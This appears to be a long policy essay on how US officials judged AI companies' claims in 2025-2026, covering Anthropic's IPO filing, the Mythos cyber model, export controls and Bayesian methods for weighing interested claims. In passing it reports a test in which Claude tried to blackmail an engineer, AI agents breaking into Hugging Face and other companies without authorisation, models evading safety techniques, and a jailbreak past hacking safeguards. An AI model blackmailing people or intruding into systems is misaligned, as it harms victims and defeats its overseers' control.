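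Anthropic used much firmer language with officials than with investors. In March 2025 it told the White House that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", but in 2026 it told investors that it "may soon" reach a threshold of faster progress. These are different claims, made more than a year apart, and the company had better evidence when it made the weaker one. The difference in wording should still matter to officials, because Anthropic wrote "will" where a mistake carried almost no legal risk and "may" where one could lead to a lawsuit.

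The widest gap concerns slowing down. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day the shares began trading, Amodei said Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic's February safety policy also makes a pause depend on competitors. Amodei's promise either goes beyond what the company had told investors in writing or leaves out the most important condition, that competitors slow down too.

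Anthropic did not present government contracts as a reason to buy its shares, at least in the passages of its filing that drew attention. It warned that its fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Nolan also counts possible nationalisation among the political risks in the filing. This is consistent with defense work being a small part of Anthropic's revenue, and it doesn't support the idea that the company's valuation depends on impressing the military.

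The S-1 is also a sales document, and Anthropic still made bold claims in it about AI's promise. It cited an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and suggested that this was probably too low, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. For comparison, world output last year was $118 trillion.

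### Why liability makes the S-1 informative

A buyer of newly issued shares can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 if the company's registration document misstates an important fact or leaves out one that readers needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully.

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83. If the S-1 turned out to have hidden something important and the price fell to $53, buyers could claim up to $30 a share, or $29.4 billion in total. Anthropic could reduce this by proving that other causes had pushed the price down. Losses are measured from the original sale price, so buyers had nothing to claim when the shares opened at $111.50. Amodei faced no comparable liability when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would soon write 90 percent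 of code.

Forecasts normally carry less legal risk than statements of fact. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects public companies from many private lawsuits over forward-looking statements if they label the statements as forecasts and add meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the company knew the forecast was false. But Congress excluded initial public offerings, in which the company usually has no record of public forecasts to check and knows far more about itself than its new investors do. The forecasts in Anthropic's S-1 therefore carried more legal risk than its later forecasts to shareholders normally will.

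A company going public still has other defences. Courts may excuse a forecast if the company gave specific warnings with it, and they tend to dismiss vague boasting because no sensible investor would rely on it. The Supreme Court held in Omnicare (2015) that a sincere opinion is not false just because it proves wrong, though it can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. Anthropic's opinion that IDC's estimate is probably too low would therefore be hard to challenge. Liability makes the S-1 more reliable on facts, such as how much of the code Claude writes, than on how much AI will change the world.

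It also gives lawyers a strong reason to list every danger they can think of. Investors may sue if a risk left off the list later does damage, while including one that never matters only makes the document longer. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies public offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages. It includes human extinction, which shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought the subject worth covering but is almost no evidence of how likely the company thinks extinction is.

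Admissions about the past are better evidence than warnings about the future. A company can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. For example, Google's parent company, Alphabet, discovered that a software bug had exposed users' data but did not mention the bug in its quarterly reports, which referred investors to earlier, general warnings about such problems. A federal appeals court let the investors' lawsuit go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle it. Anthropic has little to gain by inventing a problem when it writes that its models have already become better at evading some safety techniques, or that it has been slow to notice acceleration in the past.

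Other kinds of lawsuit, however, discourage companies from warning about danger. The groups suing Anthropic and other developers allege that the developers knew their models could cause catastrophic harm, and every public warning by an executive helps to prove that they knew. A company that thought the danger was imaginary would therefore take on some legal risk by describing it. That risk was probably small in 2023, when few people were filing such lawsuits, and it is larger now.

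### Enforcement against false AI claims

US regulators have punished companies for false claims about AI, often called "AI washing". In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 after the Securities and Exchange Commission accused them of claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In 2025 the commission and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors said workers overseas completed the purchases by hand.

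The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, has brought similar cases. DoNotPay, which sold what it called a robot lawyer, agreed to pay $193,000. Workado advertised its software as 98 percent accurate at detecting AI-written text, but the FTC said it was only 53 percent accurate on general text.

All these companies were small, and their claims were about what their products could already do. No frontier AI company is publicly known to have faced an enforcement action of this kind over a capability claim. Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. An investigation does not establish wrongdoing, however, and Axios described this one as being about safety.

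The absence of cases is weak evidence that the frontier companies have been honest. A regulator could prove that Nate's purchases were not automated by finding the people who made them. Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI knew how to build AGI is harder to check. A false benchmark score would be much easier to prosecute, but Meta and OpenAI both put some of the relevant details about their disputed scores in the small print.

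## Did officials misjudge AI because they discounted or accepted company claims?

Officials are often wrong about a new technology for reasons that have nothing to do with the companies selling it. To show that an official's mistake came from accepting or discounting company claims, a critic has to establish what the official believed and when, that trust in the companies, or distrust of them, led to that belief, that later events or tests contradicted it, and that the mistake had bad consequences. The date matters because a view of AI that was reasonable in February 2025 could be badly out of date by April 2026.

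Properly measuring someone's calibration requires many forecasts, and none of these officials made enough. But we can fairly ask whether an official was more confident than the evidence at the time justified, which is also the test of whether a company's claim is inflated.

| Case | Direction of any error | Part played by company claims |
|---|---|---|
| Vance's Paris speech, February 2025 | Slight underestimate of risk | Distrust was one cause |
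| Sacks's statements, 2025 | Underestimate | Distrust was a main cause |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Underestimate of urgency | Small; China mattered more |
| Response to Mythos, April 2026 | None shown | Officials believed a warning that largely held up |
| Commission's AGI program, November 2024 | Overestimate | Unproven |
| Buchanan's forecast, March 2025 | None shown so far | Unproven |
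| Pentagon strategy, January 2026 | Probable overestimate of reliability | Unproven; Anthropic advised more caution |
| Export controls on models, June 2026 | Plausible danger, excessive response | Officials believed one company and doubted another |

### Vance in Paris

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he warned that too much regulation might kill a young industry and suggested that AI companies asking for rules might only want to crush future competitors. He said that when a large company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the public or the company will benefit.

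Vance therefore openly distrusted companies, but he used that distrust to argue against rules and never said that AI was weak. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a favourable commentary on the speech, quotes his caveat that he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window".

The evidence at the time gave Vance some support. No model could yet complete the expert-level hacking challenges that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses. He was also still open to other views. That May he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which self-improving AI could escape human control within a few years. Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises the administration's AI policy, wrote in *AI #117* that Vance was "actually thinking about it for real".

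The administration's actions went further than the speech. On his first day back in office, Trump had revoked President Biden's AI order, which asked developers to run safety tests and report on models with possible military uses. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) says the administration spent its first year dismantling "every meaningful AI safety effort" that Biden had built. That slightly overstates what happened, because the federal AI Safety Institute survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. A year later he restricted two of Anthropic's models on national security grounds.

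Vance was somewhat too dismissive of risks that alarmed him fourteen months later, but he had never claimed to know that they were imaginary.

### Sacks and the "doomers"

David Sacks was much surer. In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduces his argument and agrees with it in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks wrote that the doomers had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the best model improves itself and leaves the others far behind. Instead, he argued, the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking each other, which should not happen if one had taken off. He expected power to stay spread among five American companies, open models and many specialised applications, and he called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself".

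Part of this has held up, since the leading companies have stayed close together. But Sacks's evidence showed only that no take-off had happened by August 2025, and the best-known scenarios had put it in 2027 or later. A close race is also poor protection against a dangerous ability, because defenders have more models to worry about if several companies can each build one that breaks into computers.

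Sacks acknowledged that the race was dynamic and "this could change", but he soon became less careful. In November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Fortune (2025) described as an alleged $1 billion plot by billionaires from the effective altruist movement. By January 2026 he was warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, according to Fortune (2026). Someone who thinks a paid network manufactures the warnings has little reason to check whether a particular warning is true.

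Sacks is the clearest case of an official who underestimated AI's risks partly because he distrusted the people describing them. The effect of his misjudgment is harder to establish. He helped lead the push to block state AI laws, but Congress refused to block them, so he did less harm (or less good, depending on one's view of those laws) than he might have.

### The reversal after Mythos

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation that would have left American companies largely free of regulation. It did call for "appropriate agencies" to have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and the national security questions they raise, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. Two days later, Axios' *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026) reported that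 White House officials were still pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI bills.

Other officials had already begun changing course. Three days after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in finance leaders to discuss what Mythos could do to the banking system. Vance, alarmed by a White House briefing, held a call with the heads of the largest AI companies, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. He told them that models like Mythos could lead to cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments could not cope with such attacks. "We all need to work together on this," he said, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint.

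Bessent and Powell acted before AISI published its tests of Mythos, so they relied partly on Anthropic's word. That was reasonable because meeting with bankers took little effort, and if Anthropic was right, the banks needed as much time as possible. AISI's results then confirmed that Mythos could take over small, weakly defended networks, so Vance was right to worry about small institutions.

The government was badly prepared to follow up. About a month after the framework came out, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps hospitals and utilities protect their computers, still had no access to Mythos, while the National Security Agency was already using it to look for flaws in Microsoft products. Platformer also describes one group of officials working to phase out Anthropic's models because of the Pentagon's supply-chain designation while another group tried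 to give more agencies access to them. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that, as late as 10 June, agency technology leaders said they had no clear direction from the White House on how to get or use Mythos.

The White House also asked Anthropic not to carry out a planned expansion of access from roughly 50 companies to 120. By early May it was considering an executive order that could require a formal government review of new models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's drug approval process. Allies of the administration objected that this would slow the industry, and some officials privately called it an overreaction.

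Trump invited technology leaders to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then called it off, saying he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, according to QOSHE's *Trump's last-minute AI order switch exposes White House divides* (2026), a copy of an article in The Hill. Politico reported that Sacks, who by then had left his post for a presidential advisory council, had phoned Trump to pass on the industry's fear that the order would be too burdensome, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026). On 2 June Trump signed an order that set up only a voluntary review before release.

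The March framework shows that the White House underestimated how soon it would need to act. If officials had expected a model like Mythos that spring, they would have arranged for CISA to use it. But distrust of companies probably wasn't the main reason for this mistake, because the White House defended its approach mostly by pointing to China. The result so far is several months of lost preparation. Unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos, but there is no public evidence that anyone used it to attack an American bank or hospital.

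### How Sacks judged the Mythos warning

On 10 April, Sacks said on *All-In*, a podcast he co-hosts, that whenever Anthropic frightens people, "you have to ask, is this a tactic?" He concluded that this warning was "more on the real side". The All-In (2026) episode page lists the topic as "serious or marketing stunt?", and StationLM's *Anthropic's $30B Ramp, Mythos Doomsday* (2026) includes a machine transcript.

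Sacks began with Anthropic's record. He had asked Grok for examples of the company's scare tactics and found what he called a pattern. This was a poor method, since the question assumed its own answer and Grok belongs to a competitor. His best example was the test in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. He said that Anthropic had prompted the model more than 200 times to get that result, and that a year later, with equally capable open models in wide use, he knew of no real case of blackmail. This is a good argument that such behaviour is not common, but a weaker one that models will stay within their limits, and three months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without authorisation.

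Sacks changed his mind by reasoning about the technology. Models that write better code are better at finding bugs, some bugs are security weaknesses, and a model that can combine several weaknesses can build a working attack. This reasoning doesn't depend on Anthropic's honesty. Sacks estimated that Chinese open models were about six months behind and said that companies should use that time to fix their software. He also correctly expected OpenAI to have a similar model within weeks.

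Sacks's judgment was better than that of Chamath Palihapitiya, another host, and more independent than that of Brad Gerstner, a guest who has invested in Anthropic. Palihapitiya relied only on the record of past warnings and called this one "mostly theater". He recalled that in 2019 OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-2, a model that looks trivial today, because of fears about misinformation. Gerstner said Anthropic deserved a lot of credit.

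Sacks changed his mind about the danger much more than about policy. He later complained on the podcast that people were treating Mythos like "some existential threat", and said it wasn't one as long as everyone used the new tools to improve their security. Then he helped stop the May order. Those positions are consistent if one believes that companies will improve their security without being required to. But if the six-month estimate is right, a small-town water plant with no security staff still has little time to do so.

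### The Manhattan Project proposal and Buchanan's forecast

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as systems that equal or beat people in every area of thought. It wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies.

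The commission was far too confident. It gave little evidence that China was in an all-out race for AGI, and later events have raised more doubts. When Washington agreed to sell China the H200 chip, Beijing discouraged its own labs from buying it, although it was better than Chinese chips, as Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, an essay on Lawfare. They argue that a country in an all-out race would have taken the better chip. China may instead be preparing for a longer race in which it makes its own chips, but this would also weaken the case for a crash program. The comparison with the atomic bomb is also flawed because there is no agreed test for AGI, whereas everyone could tell whether the bomb worked.

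It is unclear whether company claims misled the commission. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who promoted the idea, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, and AI companies would have received much of the program's money. But the commission's job is to study competition with China, so it had little need for a company to suggest a race. Congress never created the program, so the mistake had almost no effect.

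Ben Buchanan, Biden's White House adviser on AI, made a more careful forecast. On Ezra Klein's podcast in March 2025, he said that he disliked the term AGI but expected extraordinarily capable systems quite soon, probably during Trump's presidency. The New York Times's title for the episode, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, was much stronger than what he said.

Trump's term runs until January 2029, so Buchanan's forecast has not failed, and AI progress since he made it has mostly supported it. He might still have trusted the labs too much, but nobody has shown that he did. The policy that depended most on his timing being right was the Diffusion Rule on chip exports, which Trump soon scrapped.

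### The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy

In January 2026 the Pentagon published a strategy to become an "AI-first" force. The Pentagon promised to remove "bureaucratic barriers", turn intelligence "into weapons in hours not years", and give American models to three million military and civilian staff at every classification level. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. According to the strategy, moving too slowly is a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend.

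Critics writing in The Conversation called this "AI peacocking", meaning loud display that hides unreliable systems. Their main evidence was an MIT study that found 95 percent of organisations had got no return on their investment in generative AI. That is weak evidence about the military, because a business can fail to profit from a tool that works. They also misread the strategy when they asked why three million civilians needed military AI, since that figure includes the troops.

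They were probably right about reliability, though, as Microsoft's document-editing test suggests. A 30-day deadline also leaves little time to find out how a new model behaves on military tasks. An error in a list of targets is more serious than one in an office memo because it can kill people.

Hegseth may have got his optimism from sales briefings, but there is no public record of what the companies said in them. The one relevant public statement, Amodei's warning about autonomous weapons a month after the strategy came out, is evidence against that explanation, since the buyer wanted fewer limits than the seller thought safe. Hegseth's preference for speed also suggests that he knew about the reliability problem and accepted it, which would make his decision a choice about risk as well as a possible misjudgment of AI. Outsiders don't know what harm that decision has caused.

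### The June 2026 export controls

On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was a powerful cyber model, and Fable 5 was the version of it that Anthropic sold to the public. The order applied even to foreigners inside the United States, according to Kahn (2026). Anthropic could not tell in real time which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government had put export controls on AI chips before, but never on a model.

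The department cited a possible "jailbreak", a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, in this case those against hacking. Amazon had apparently reported the flaw. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* calls this surprising because Amazon invests in Anthropic and runs its models for customers. Amazon took its concerns to Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Anthropic called the dispute a misunderstanding, while White House officials suggested that the company's leaders were too relaxed about a real threat.

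Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", meaning the risk that the models would reach the wrong people. In return, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious use it found, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick also gave a vaguer reason, that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

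Officials had some reason to worry. AISI had shown what an earlier Mythos could do to weak networks, and Amazon's warning was more believable because Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic got into trouble. But the order was poorly suited to the danger. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so the safeguards needed repair, or the model needed to be withdrawn until Anthropic had repaired them. The order led to a withdrawal only because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality.

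Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order taught foreign customers not to depend on American AI. The day after it, the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open model that it advertised as free of borders, and a Japanese lab promised frontier ability without the risk of export controls. This was good advertising, but Z.ai must have started building its model before the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser also say that Chinese open models had grown from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, to about 61 percent of usage among its top models. Most of that growth must have come before June, so the order can't explain it. Foreign customers may have lost trust in American AI, but nobody has measured that loss well.

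The essay also exaggerates when it says the ban locked most of the labs' engineers out of their own models. It bases this on a figure that up to 70 percent of technical staff are foreign-born, but many of them may be American citizens.

The controls were an overreaction, at least in their form. Officials took Anthropic's earlier account of its models' power seriously and trusted Amazon about the flaw, but they rejected Anthropic's reassurance, so the controls do not show that they believed everything Anthropic told them. The known harm was that customers in the United States and abroad lost access to the models for eighteen days. Some of them were presumably using the models to repair their own software.

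### Ability and operational power

Officials can also mistake a model's ability in a test for its ability in real operations, an error The Cipher Brief's contributor warned about. An attacker with a jailbroken model still needs a way into a network, a useful target, a way to avoid discovery, and a plan for what to do with stolen data or a disabled machine. AISI's simulations covered only some of these needs.

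Chris McGuire, who worked on national security under Biden, made this mistake when he told GZERO Media that Anthropic would have a model "twice as powerful" as Mythos in four months and one eight times as powerful in a year. Those numbers resemble the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, but a model that can complete tasks eight times as long does not give its owner eight times as much power over an enemy.

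This argument counts more against the Pentagon's strategy than against Vance's worry. Vance was worried about small institutions with weak defences, where a successful test may differ very little from a successful attack. The agents' later break-ins at real companies also narrow the gap between tests and attacks. Armies, however, face opponents who are trying to deceive them.

### Other causes

Most of these officials discounted only some of what the companies said. The administration rejected Anthropic's warnings but readily accepted other companies' claims about China and the burden of regulation. Trump pulled the May order, for example, though nobody had published evidence of how burdensome a review would be. If officials had distrusted companies in general, they would have asked for that evidence too.

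Rivalry with China explains more of what officials did than distrust of company claims does. It motivated the commission's program, the March framework and much of the Pentagon's hurry. Ideology also mattered, since Vance and Sacks oppose most regulation in any industry. But conservatives disagreed sharply among themselves. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, called the argument over AI "the most brutal fight in Washington" (Mitchell 2026, *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*).

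Donors may have had some influence on these decisions, but there is no public evidence that a donation changed any of them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political fund in 2025. On the other side, a leader of the political group that Anthropic funds welcomed the administration's turn toward oversight in May.

The shortage of technical staff is probably the most important of these causes, because it can lead officials to accept false claims or dismiss true ones. An official who can't test a model has to rely on either the company's word or a hunch about its motives. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes the federal testing center in November 2026. The center received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and a twentieth of the maximum for a single Pentagon AI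 award. The government had hired and fired a director within days in April, the month of the Mythos announcement, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center had also stopped publishing its research. OpenAI was among those asking for more money for the center, so at least one company wanted the government to be better able to check its claims.

Personal rivalries made the shortage worse. By June, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were fighting over who should lead the response to Anthropic's models, and Cairncross's head of policy was about to leave.

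### The split in autumn 2026

In September the administration was still divided. Senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to work out possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department and the White House technology office were also at odds. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (quoted in Gold, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026).

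Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, favoured some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael feared that new rules would slow development or protect the biggest companies from competition. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes a new task force that had 120 days to reconcile the two sides. Scott Kupor, one of its leaders, argued that rigid legislation would soon be obsolete. He and other officials expected outside audits and reports to company boards to provide much of the oversight, because misleading statements about them could break securities law. But securities law protects investors, so a hospital would need a different law if an AI agent damaged its computers.

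Bessent has the best record of these officials. He took Mythos seriously within days, began with a modest response and kept working toward voluntary reviews, even though he insisted that America could not pause while China continued. His part in the June controls counts somewhat against him, but how much depends on whether he asked for them or only passed on Amazon's warning.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also treated AI companies' motives for lobbying and the reality of the incidents as separate questions, though others conflated them. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that he warned that companies might use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, and that he opened an investigation of those same companies after their agents' break-ins.

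Trump went furthest in the other direction when he dismissed warnings that AI could wipe out humanity as a "hoax", according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). Nobody can yet show that they are right, but a hoax is a deliberate deception, and the Anthropic researcher who gave up his shares before resigning with such a warning was plainly not trying to profit from one. By 19 November Trump was more measured, telling Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*. He still rejected any international regulation.

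## How should an official weigh a claim from a company that profits from it?

An official who can't test a model can still use Bayes' rule to work out how much a company's word should count:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the claim is false)

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 percent means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

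Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a company's new agent can plan supply convoys as reliably as experienced staff, and the company then tells the Pentagon that it can. If the agent can do this, the company would say so 90 percent of the time, since it might occasionally keep quiet to protect a secret. If the agent can't, the company would still say so 60 percent of the time, because it wants the contract and may have fooled itself. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. That raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.375, which is a probability of about 27 percent, so the company's claim should raise the official's confidence only a little.

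An outside laboratory then tests the agent. The test passes 80 percent of agents that can do the job and 10 percent of those that can't, so a pass multiplies the odds that the agent can do the job by 8. If the agent passes, those odds rise from 0.375 to 3, a probability of 75 percent. If it fails, the probability falls to about 8 percent.

Now suppose the company would be just as likely to make its claim if the claim were false. The ratio is then 1, and the official should still think the claim has a 20 percent chance of being true. Discounting a claim completely means ignoring it, not believing its opposite. Chamath Palihapitiya went further when he concluded from Anthropic's past warnings that its warning about Mythos was "mostly theater". A claim should lower an official's belief only if the company is more likely to make it when it is false. That can happen, for example if companies with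 good results publish them and companies without good results talk about the future, but an official needs evidence of such a pattern.

The 60 percent is the hardest number to estimate. An official can estimate it roughly from the company's record, provided the record isn't selective. David Sacks asked a chatbot only for examples of Anthropic's scare tactics, so he learned about its false alarms but not about warnings that proved correct or dangers it had failed to mention. Separate records for different kinds of claim also help, because a company may report its test scores carefully and still be careless about dates for AGI.

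The official's decision also depends on the cost of being wrong. If a $1 million precaution would prevent a $10 million loss were the claim true, it is worth taking when the probability that the claim is true exceeds 10 percent. An official who put that probability at 20 percent before hearing from the company should already take the precaution. If the precaution costs $5 million, the threshold is 50 percent. A positive test would raise the probability enough to justify that expense, but the company's word alone would not.

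### When the company controls the test

The outside test is much weaker evidence if the company can choose which result the official sees. Suppose the company arranges five independent tests and reports only the best. An agent that can't do the job will pass at least once about 41 percent of the time, and a good agent almost always will. The ratio of a good agent's chance of passing to a bad one's falls from 8 to about 2.4, so the official should be 48 percent confident that the agent can do the job, instead of 75 percent. An official who doesn't know about the other four tests will still be 75 percent confident. Meta's private leaderboard variants caused the same problem.

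A veto over publication is different because, if the laboratory runs only one test and the company can suppress a failure, a published pass is still good evidence. But the official may never hear about a failure. Silence is almost no evidence unless the official knows that the test took place, in which case it means the agent failed, and the probability drops to 8 percent. A public list of tests that have started would therefore be useful even if companies could keep some results secret.

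The official also has to check that the two pieces of evidence are separate. If both rest on the same data, as Anthropic's and METR's estimates of Anthropic's research speed do, multiplying their full likelihood ratios would count some of the evidence twice.

### What talk and silence can tell an official

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that a speaker with a stake in the listener's decision can still be informative when claims carry no penalty and nobody can check them, but only vaguely.

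Suppose a danger lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely, and an official wants precautions to match it. The company knows the true level but always wants precautions 10 points higher, perhaps because they would burden its rivals. If the official believed whatever number the company gave, the company would add 10 to the true one. The official would learn to subtract 10, the company would add more, and exact numbers would soon mean nothing. In the most informative outcome, the company says only whether the danger is below or above 30, and the official sets precautions at 15 or 65, the middle of each range. A company that knows the danger is 20 wants precautions of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it has no reason to lie. If the company wanted precautions 25 or more points higher than the danger, the official could learn nothing from its claims.

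An official should treat a precise claim as a rough one when the company making it stands to profit. The official can take Anthropic's "late 2026 or 2027" to mean that the company expects powerful AI fairly soon, but shouldn't plan around the exact year.

Crawford and Sobel's model fits AI imperfectly. They assumed that the speaker knows the truth, but nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so an official who corrects for a company's bias will still be misled by its honest mistakes. They also assumed that the listener knows the size and direction of the bias, but critics of AI companies disagree even about the direction. Finally, they assumed that the speaker faces no penalty for exaggerating, but AI companies address officials, customers and investors at the same time, and an investor who hears an inflated claim may sue.

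An official can learn more from a company's silence than from its statements when the company could prove what it says. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why in separate papers in 1981. Suppose ten companies know their scores on a test, which are 10, 20 and so on up to 100. Each can publish its score but can't fake it. If buyers assume that a silent company has the average score of 55, every company with 60 or more will publish. The silent companies now average 30, so those with 40 and 50 publish too. This continues until only the company with 10, which gains nothing by publishing, stays silent. Buyers should therefore assume the worst about a seller that stays silent about a fact it could easily prove.

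Officials can use this argument when a company advertises one benchmark and leaves out another that its competitors report. It works less well if publishing would cause harm or if nobody knows whether the company has the information. Anthropic withheld details of the flaws Mythos found because attackers could have used them, and a responsible company with excellent evidence would have done the same. Trade secrets are easier to use as an excuse, but they are sometimes a legitimate reason. The argument also doesn't apply to forecasts, since no company can prove in advance when something will happen. When disclosure would cause harm, a company can show the evidence to an outsider who can say publicly whether the secrecy was justified.

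### Accusers have interests too

The same arithmetic applies to people who call a company's claims hype. Suppose a competitor would dismiss the claim about the convoy agent 90 percent of the time if it were false and 70 percent of the time if it were true. An official who initially thinks the claim is 20 percent likely to be true, and hears only the competitor's dismissal, should lower that estimate to about 16 percent. Jensen Huang's dismissal of the doomsayers should shift an official's estimate by a roughly similar amount, because he has an interest in selling chips.

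Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in *A Model of Expertise* (2001) that a decision maker gains from consulting two experts with opposite biases, but not from adding a second expert with a bias in the same direction as the first. The experts in their model know the truth, which is too generous an assumption for forecasts about AI.

Statements against the speaker's interest deserve much more weight than statements that serve it. Sacks distrusted Anthropic and opposed most regulation, so he probably wouldn't have called its Mythos warning "more on the real side" unless he believed it. For the same reason, Dario Amodei's statement that frontier models were not reliable enough to run weapons by themselves is better evidence than the same statement from a competitor would have been.

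Officials don't have to trust an accuser when anyone can check the accusation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the terms OpenAI gave its outside assessors. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which gives it a reason to be harsh. But one of the assessors, Apollo Research, has published its terms, and they include several of the restrictions the article criticises. They also allow Apollo to publish unfavourable findings, so "at all" in the headline goes too far.

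Evaluators have interests too. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, but its donors may expect it to find serious risks. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Apollo offers its own product for monitoring AI agents. When it argues that outside testers need much deeper access to AI companies, it is also arguing for more of its own kind of work, though it may well be right.

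### Checks by governments and outsiders

| Check | Who pays | Who controls access | What it can verify | What it can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon testing | Taxpayers | Pentagon, but companies can withhold model weights | Performance on a defined military task | Hidden faults, or behaviour after an update |
| US and UK institutes | Taxpayers | Companies, by voluntary agreement | Specific abilities, such as hacking | AGI dates, or productivity inside a company |
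| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic, within agreed limits | Much of the evidence behind its safety claims | Redacted evidence, as far as readers are concerned |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Safety practices inside the company | Whether a less interested evaluator would agree |
| OpenAI's assessors | METR's donors for its part | OpenAI | Selected claims about alignment and safeguards | Most claims about what the models can do |
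| Payment for tested performance | Taxpayers, in full only if the system passes | Buyer | Whatever the test measures | Everything else |

### Testing at the Pentagon

Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now thought the Pentagon had bought frontier AI in 2025 without properly checking it. She told DefenseScoop that independent assessment of a vendor's claims had always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. In her view, the four awards came too quickly for such an assessment, and published test results suggested the models would fall short of the usual military standards. When DefenseScoop asked what the Pentagon had done to establish that it could trust the models, an official said it would assess their risks during prototyping.

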